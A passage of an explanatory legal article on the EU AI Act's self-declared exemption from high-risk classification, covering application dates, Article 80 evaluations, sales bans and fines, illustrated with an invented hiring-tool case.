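An authority that finds an entry unclear can ask the provider for its documented assessment. Article 6(4) does not require any prior suspicion, so an authority could also request the assessments for every exempt hiring tool it knows of, or for a random sample. This is probably the easiest way to find weak claims, because a provider that has to explain in writing why its system does not profile people may reveal that it does. But the provider writes both the entry and the assessment, and a well-drafted assessment can describe a harmless system that differs from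 the real product.

Complaints can provide evidence from outside the company. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision on the classification. For systems it supervises, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report infringements, according to 高.

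The people a system affects are poorly placed to complain under Article 85. An organisation that uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must inform them, but the exemption removes that duty, so a rejected job applicant may never learn that the software exists. Better-informed complaints are likely to come from competitors, staff representatives and the provider's own employees. A competitor that has paid for full compliance has an obvious motive to complain and can use the register to identify the provider.

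Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, are another possible source. Article 77 gives them access to documents they need for their work. Since the Act's 2026 amendment, they request these documents from the market surveillance authority, which must provide access without undue delay and, if necessary, obtain them from the provider or the user. An equality body therefore depends on an authority that some countries have not yet set up. But a recital confirms that these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly, so a data protection authority that is already investigating a company under the GDPR does not have to wait for the market surveillance authority.

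The amendment may also have widened this access. The original Article 77 covered documents relating to the use of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so a provider could have objected that its exempt system was not high-risk. The new wording covers "any information or documentation created or maintained" under the Act, without that restriction, which should include the assessment behind a self-declaration. The two kinds of authority must now cooperate and exchange information. An equality body that notices a pattern of complaints about one recruitment tool can therefore ask for the provider's file and tell the market surveillance authority if the file does not match what applicants experienced.

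### When the rules start to apply

Article 6(3) applies to listed systems from 2 December 2027. The legislators postponed this from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were late. The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 6 is in Section 1. Article 49(2) is in Section 5 and Article 80 is in a different chapter, so going by the amendment's wording, both have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application according to European Parliament Research.

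Read literally, the rules would already require a provider to register a system as exempt from the high-risk classification, although neither the exemption nor the classification applies yet. The European Commission has not clearly addressed this. In its draft guidelines, it says that Article 6(2) "and the corresponding obligations for high-risk AI systems" are postponed to December 2027, but mentions neither Article 49(2) nor Article 80. An exempt system is not high-risk, so the phrase does not obviously cover its registration. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement "for applicable rules", which does not settle whether registration is postponed.

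Articles 49(2) and 80 are best read as having no practical effect on self-declarations before December 2027. Article 49(2) concerns a provider that has concluded its system is not high-risk "according to Article 6(3)", and nobody needs to reach that conclusion while Article 6(2) makes no system high-risk. A review under Article 80 would also be pointless, because the authority could only order the provider to meet requirements that do not apply yet. The duty to document the assessment is in Article 6(4) and therefore also starts in December 2027, so until then a provider need not have a file to show. Still, the legislators could have avoided this uncertainty by postponing Article 49(2) as well, and a cautious provider that has already made its assessment may want to ask its authority whether Article 49(2) already applies to it.

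### Systems already on the market

Many listed systems will remain outside the rules after that date. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules took effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The draft guidelines still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, but the European Union's 2026 amendment replaced it with the date on which Chapter III applies. For listed systems, that should mean 2 December 2027, although different sections of the chapter start on different dates.

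Whether the high-risk requirements apply depends on when the provider first put that type and model on the EU market. According to a recital, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off may keep selling others without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. A company could thus launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. It would not need the exemption, so an authority would gain nothing by challenging a claim to it. The register will probably contain little about these older products, since providers must register a system before it goes on the market.

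Most software changes often, so the definition of a significant change matters. A recital in the original Act equates it with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale. The definition is hard to apply to older systems because they have usually not had this assessment. Replacing the underlying model would presumably count as a significant change. Monthly retraining on new data is harder to classify, and a provider that wants to keep its old status has a reason to call every update minor.

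Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A provider whose older product helps a welfare agency process claims will then have to meet the requirements or argue that the product is exempt, so authorities may see a second wave of self-declarations around that time. Private employers, banks and insurers have no such deadline and can keep using an unchanged system they bought before December 2027 indefinitely, without anyone having to justify its classification.

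## How an authority overturns a self-declaration and when it can fine the provider

Authorities have had no real occasion to overturn a self-declaration yet, because the high-risk rules for listed systems do not apply until December 2027. The text of the law and the Commission's draft guidelines are the only guide to how a case would proceed.

In an invented example, an Austrian software company launches a tool in 2028 that reads job applications, compares each applicant's skills and experience with the vacancy, scores everyone out of 100 and shows the recruiter a ranked list. Employers in Austria, Germany and Italy buy it. The company registers the tool as exempt, claiming that the ranking is only a preparatory task because the recruiter can open every application, change the order and make the final choice. The company has no general-purpose model of its own, so national authorities are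 responsible, not the AI Office.

### Opening an evaluation

*Article 80*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the procedure in eight paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires a market surveillance authority to evaluate a system declared exempt if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system is in fact high-risk. The Act does not define sufficient reason. It must mean less than proof, since the evaluation comes afterwards, but presumably more than a hunch. A promise on the Austrian company's website to "find your ten best candidates" would probably be enough. Paragraph 8 allows "appropriate checks" using the EU database, so an authority can look for such contradictions without waiting for a complaint.

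Once it has sufficient reason, the authority must carry out an evaluation. The Act uses "shall" here, but the European Commission's draft guidelines use "may". The difference could matter to a competitor that wants a court to order an inactive authority to act, although whether a competitor can bring such a case depends on national law.

Paragraph 1 covers only systems that the provider has classified as not high-risk under Article 6(3). If the Austrian company had maintained that its tool was not a recruitment system, paragraph 1 would not cover it, even though the article's heading refers more broadly to Annex III. The authority would have to use its general powers or Article 79, a parallel procedure for systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that denies its system falls under Annex III therefore has a procedural advantage over one that admits it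 does and claims the exemption, which seems the wrong way round.

Under Article 80 the authority applies the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, and does not have to show any risk. The guidelines carry more weight here than non-binding guidance usually does, because the Act makes them part of the basis for the authority's evaluation. A provider whose product closely matches one of the guidelines' examples of exempt systems has a good defence at this stage, though a court could still disagree with the example.

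### Why the ranking tool fails

In the draft, the European Commission treats scoring or ranking applicants as evaluating them, which goes beyond a preparatory task. Its permitted examples in recruitment are much more modest. Software may convert file formats, sort degrees into standard categories without weighing them, or organise CVs in a database that recruiters search themselves. (The draft calls the CV database a narrow procedural task but cites the condition on preparatory tasks, presumably by mistake.)

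The company would reply that the recruiter decides. The draft discusses almost the same case, a job-matching tool that gives recruiters a "top 5" they can review and override, and the Commission classifies it as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input for the decision. It is enough that a system "appreciably influences" the process, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. Letting recruiters choose the criteria doesn't help the company either, since the high-risk examples also include a tool that searches for candidates by criteria a recruiter has entered. An employer with 600 applications and one recruiter will probably read little beyond the top of the list.

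The tool profiles candidates by processing their personal data to judge how suitable they are for a job, so it could not be exempt even if ranking were a preparatory task. An authority would do well to start with profiling, because it could then avoid an argument about how much the ranking influences recruiters.

### What the provider must then do

Once the authority finds that the tool is high-risk, it must "without undue delay" order the company to bring the tool into compliance and take appropriate corrective action. The company must then meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, complete the conformity assessment and register the tool as high-risk, which it should have done before launch.

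The authority may set a deadline, and the Act does not limit its length. Article 79 allows at most 15 working days for correcting a system that presents a risk, but Article 80 has no such limit. This is sensible, since no company could bring a system into compliance with the high-risk requirements in three weeks. The authority should always set a deadline, even though it is optional, because it can fine the provider for non-compliance or ban sales only after a deadline has passed.

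Article 80 does not settle whether the company may keep selling the tool in the meantime. The authority could presumably demand a pause as "appropriate corrective action", and it probably should if employers are using the tool to reject people every day.

The company also has cheaper options. It could withdraw the tool, or remove the scores and the ranking and sell the rest as a searchable CV archive, which could qualify for the exemption. The authority would also want the sales material changed, and would have to check that the ranking function had been removed, not just switched off by default.

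Paragraph 5 requires the correction to cover every copy on the EU market, including those in Germany and Italy. Under paragraph 3, the Austrian authority must tell the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered. Article 80 does not make the finding binding on other authorities, although the European Commission expects a high-risk classification to have the same effect throughout the EU.

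The order also gives employers that use the tool the duties of deployers. Applicants can rely on Article 86, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces. If an employer bases a decision on a listed high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects an applicant in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role. Applicants rejected before the order could argue that the tool was high-risk all along, but Article 80 does not require anyone to tell them about the order.

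### A sales ban and its review

If the company does not take adequate corrective action by the deadline, part of Article 79 applies under paragraph 6. According to Springlex's *Article 79*, an annotated copy of that provision, the Austrian authority must then take provisional measures. It can prohibit or restrict sales in Austria, withdraw the tool from the market or recall it. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, and include the company's arguments in the notice.

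The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If none of them does, the law treats the measure as justified, and the other authorities must ensure appropriate restrictions on their own markets. A ban in one country can thus extend across the EU without separate evaluations in the other 26 countries.

If another authority objects, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission reviews it. *Article 81* requires the Commission to consult the national authority and the company, and to decide within six months. If it finds the measure unjustified, the country must withdraw it, according to the web page *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure*. Nothing in Article 79 suspends the Austrian ban during the review, so a company that turns out to be right could lose its home market for months.

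Countries can use this formal procedure to settle a disagreement only if the provider disobeys. If the Austrian company obeys the first order, a German authority that thinks the Austrian authority read the exemption too strictly cannot formally object. It also cannot formally object if the Austrian authority clears the tool, although it could then open its own evaluation.

### Hearings and appeals

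Under Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, an authority must normally hear a company before taking a measure against it. Article 79 of the AI Act expressly applies Article 18 to orders to correct a risky system. Article 80 does not repeat that sentence or mention a hearing, but according to a recital in the EU's 2026 amendment, these procedural rights should apply to providers of AI systems. An authority that ordered the Austrian company to comply without hearing it first would therefore be taking a considerable legal risk.

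The company can challenge a fine in court, because Article 99(10) requires effective judicial remedies and due process. It could presumably challenge the order to comply as well. The case would go to the Austrian courts, which can ask the Court of Justice to interpret Article 6(3). Its ruling would probably be the first authoritative answer on what a preparatory task is.

### Fines for missing the deadline and for circumvention

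Under Article 80(4), a provider is liable to a fine, whatever its motives, if it does not bring its system into compliance by the deadline. Under Article 80(7), it is also liable if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements, even if it corrects the system promptly.

The words "in order to" imply a purpose, so carelessness is not enough for a fine. The legislature used broader wording in *Article 101*, which lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models that infringe the Act "intentionally or negligently". BSA's request for leniency towards good-faith mistakes therefore seems largely unnecessary for this fine.

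Proving the purpose will be difficult. The "Protection against circumvention" part of the draft guidelines is a single paragraph that summarises Article 80 and offers no advice on evidence. The passages on split systems and on disclaimers are more useful.

The European Commission judges the components of a larger system together so that providers cannot evade the rules by splitting it up, but "genuinely separable" functions can still be exempt if their outputs do not influence the individual case. If the Austrian company had divided its tool into three products, which extracted skills from CVs, calculated how well they matched the vacancy and sorted the results, and had registered each as exempt, the combined tool would still be high-risk. The division would not prove that the company meant to evade the rules, because developers also split software into modules for ordinary technical reasons.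 It would look far more suspicious if customers could not use the modules separately, or if it came soon after a lawyer had advised that the complete tool was high-risk.

Disclaimers raise a similar problem. The European Commission's rule that marketing can override an exclusion in the terms of service concerns classification and doesn't require proof of motive. But a contradiction between the marketing and the terms can also be evidence of motive, because whoever wrote the disclaimer evidently knew that the use was sensitive. A small firm might answer that its marketing staff never read the terms. To rebut that, an authority would need internal messages, earlier drafts of the assessment, or perhaps an investor presentation on how much the company saves by avoiding the high-risk rules.

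The timing of evidence could also cause problems, because Article 80(7) refers to what the authority establishes "in the course of the evaluation". If an employee hands over incriminating emails a year after the case has closed, the authority may have to open a new evaluation, and the provider could object that the classification is no longer in doubt.

### Whether an honest mistake can lead to a fine

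If the Austrian company sincerely believed that ranking was preparatory and complied on time, neither fine in Article 80 applies. On the lenient reading, the company owes no fine at all, because Article 80 deals specifically with wrong self-declarations and gives the provider a chance to correct them. If every wrong declaration led to a fine, the purpose requirement in Article 80(7) would have little effect. The negotiating history also supports this reading, because the legislators dropped Parliament's proposed fine for misclassification, which did not depend on motive.

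On the strict reading, the company is still liable for selling a high-risk system that did not meet the requirements. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose and on Article 6(3), whatever the provider believed. The European Commission also notes in its draft that a high-risk system must meet the requirements when the provider places it on the market. The tool did not meet them, so the company breached Article 16, which lists the obligations of providers of high-risk systems.

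Article 99 makes that breach punishable even without intent. When deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be, an authority considers the "intentional or negligent character of the infringement" among other factors, according to the text in Eduverse. Article 80 does not rule out fines other than the two it provides for.

The strict reading fits the wording somewhat better, but it gives Article 80(7) little effect beyond making clear that a provider who cheated cannot escape a fine by correcting the system. In practice the two readings may often lead to the same result. An authority also has to consider how long the infringement lasted, how many people it affected and how well the provider cooperated, and it might reasonably decide not to fine a company for a first mistake corrected on time. A provider cannot count on this, so its best protection is a candid written assessment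 that explains why the condition seemed to apply, preferably by comparison with an example in the guidelines.

### Which level of fine applies

The two paragraphs of Article 80 that provide for fines refer to "fines in accordance with Article 99" but do not set an amount. The obvious candidate is Article 99(4), which caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the provisions it lists. According to the amended text in Eduverse, the list does not include Article 6(4) on documentation, Article 49(2) on registration or Article 80 itself. The 2026 amendment added only certain Article 25 duties on cooperation between companies in the supply chain.

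If the system is in fact high-risk, Article 80's absence from the list of provisions that carry the 3% fine probably doesn't matter. A provider that misses the deadline, or that passed off a high-risk system as exempt, has normally also breached Article 16, which is on the list, so the 3% level should apply to both fines. A defence lawyer could argue that a penalty needs an explicit basis, so Article 80 would have to be listed. But the fine for deliberate evasion would then depend on each country's own penalty rules, which the legislature is unlikely to have wanted.

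Article 16 does not apply to a provider whose system is genuinely exempt but who fails to document the assessment or register the system, so the penalty depends on national law. The 2024 text of Article 99(1), reproduced in *Article 99*, required member states to lay down penalties for "infringements of this Regulation". The European Union changed this to "any infringement" in 2026 and added administrative fines to the penalties that national rules may include. Every country should therefore have a penalty for failing to register, but the Act does not set the amount. A country that only copied the Article 99(4) list into its own law would leave the failure unpunished.

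A provider that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined separately, up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This fine could apply to a provider whose written assessment describes a more harmless product than the one it sells, and the authority would not have to prove why the provider did this. The fine does not cover a false entry in the EU database, because a provider does not make that entry in reply to a request.

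For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the fixed amount and the percentage. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower. Since the 2026 amendment the lower figure also applies to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category. With invented turnover figures, the maximums are:

| Provider | Worldwide annual turnover | Maximum under Article 99(4) | Maximum for misleading information |
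|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | €2 billion | €60 million | €20 million |
| Large company | €200 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Small company | €4 million | €120,000 | €40,000 |

The large company with a turnover of €200 million faces the highest maximum fine relative to its size, at 7.5% of turnover. The small company's maximum of €120,000 could well be less than the cost of several months of compliance work. An authority can consider what a provider saved by breaking the rules, but it cannot exceed the maximum, so a small provider may have more to fear from a sales ban than from a fine. A public agency that develops its own tool might face no fine, because each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies.

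### When the AI Office is responsible

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can impose fines at the 3% level for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". The EU added this rule in 2026 as Article 75c. If OpenAI failed to register an exempt hiring tool built on its own model, it could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. A start-up that made the same omission with a similar tool built on OpenAI's model would face whatever penalty its national law provides. The rules differ because the AI Office acts under EU law and would otherwise have had no clear basis for a fine.

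The AI Office must first send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. The company can see the file, except for confidential information and internal documents. It can also offer commitments, such as removing a ranking function. The AI Office can make these commitments binding and close the case without a fine. If the company breaks them, the AI Office can reopen the case.

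To enforce a decision, the AI Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, that is about €274,000 a day. The AI Office has five years to act, counted from the day a continuing infringement ends. It must publish its decisions and name the companies. A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.
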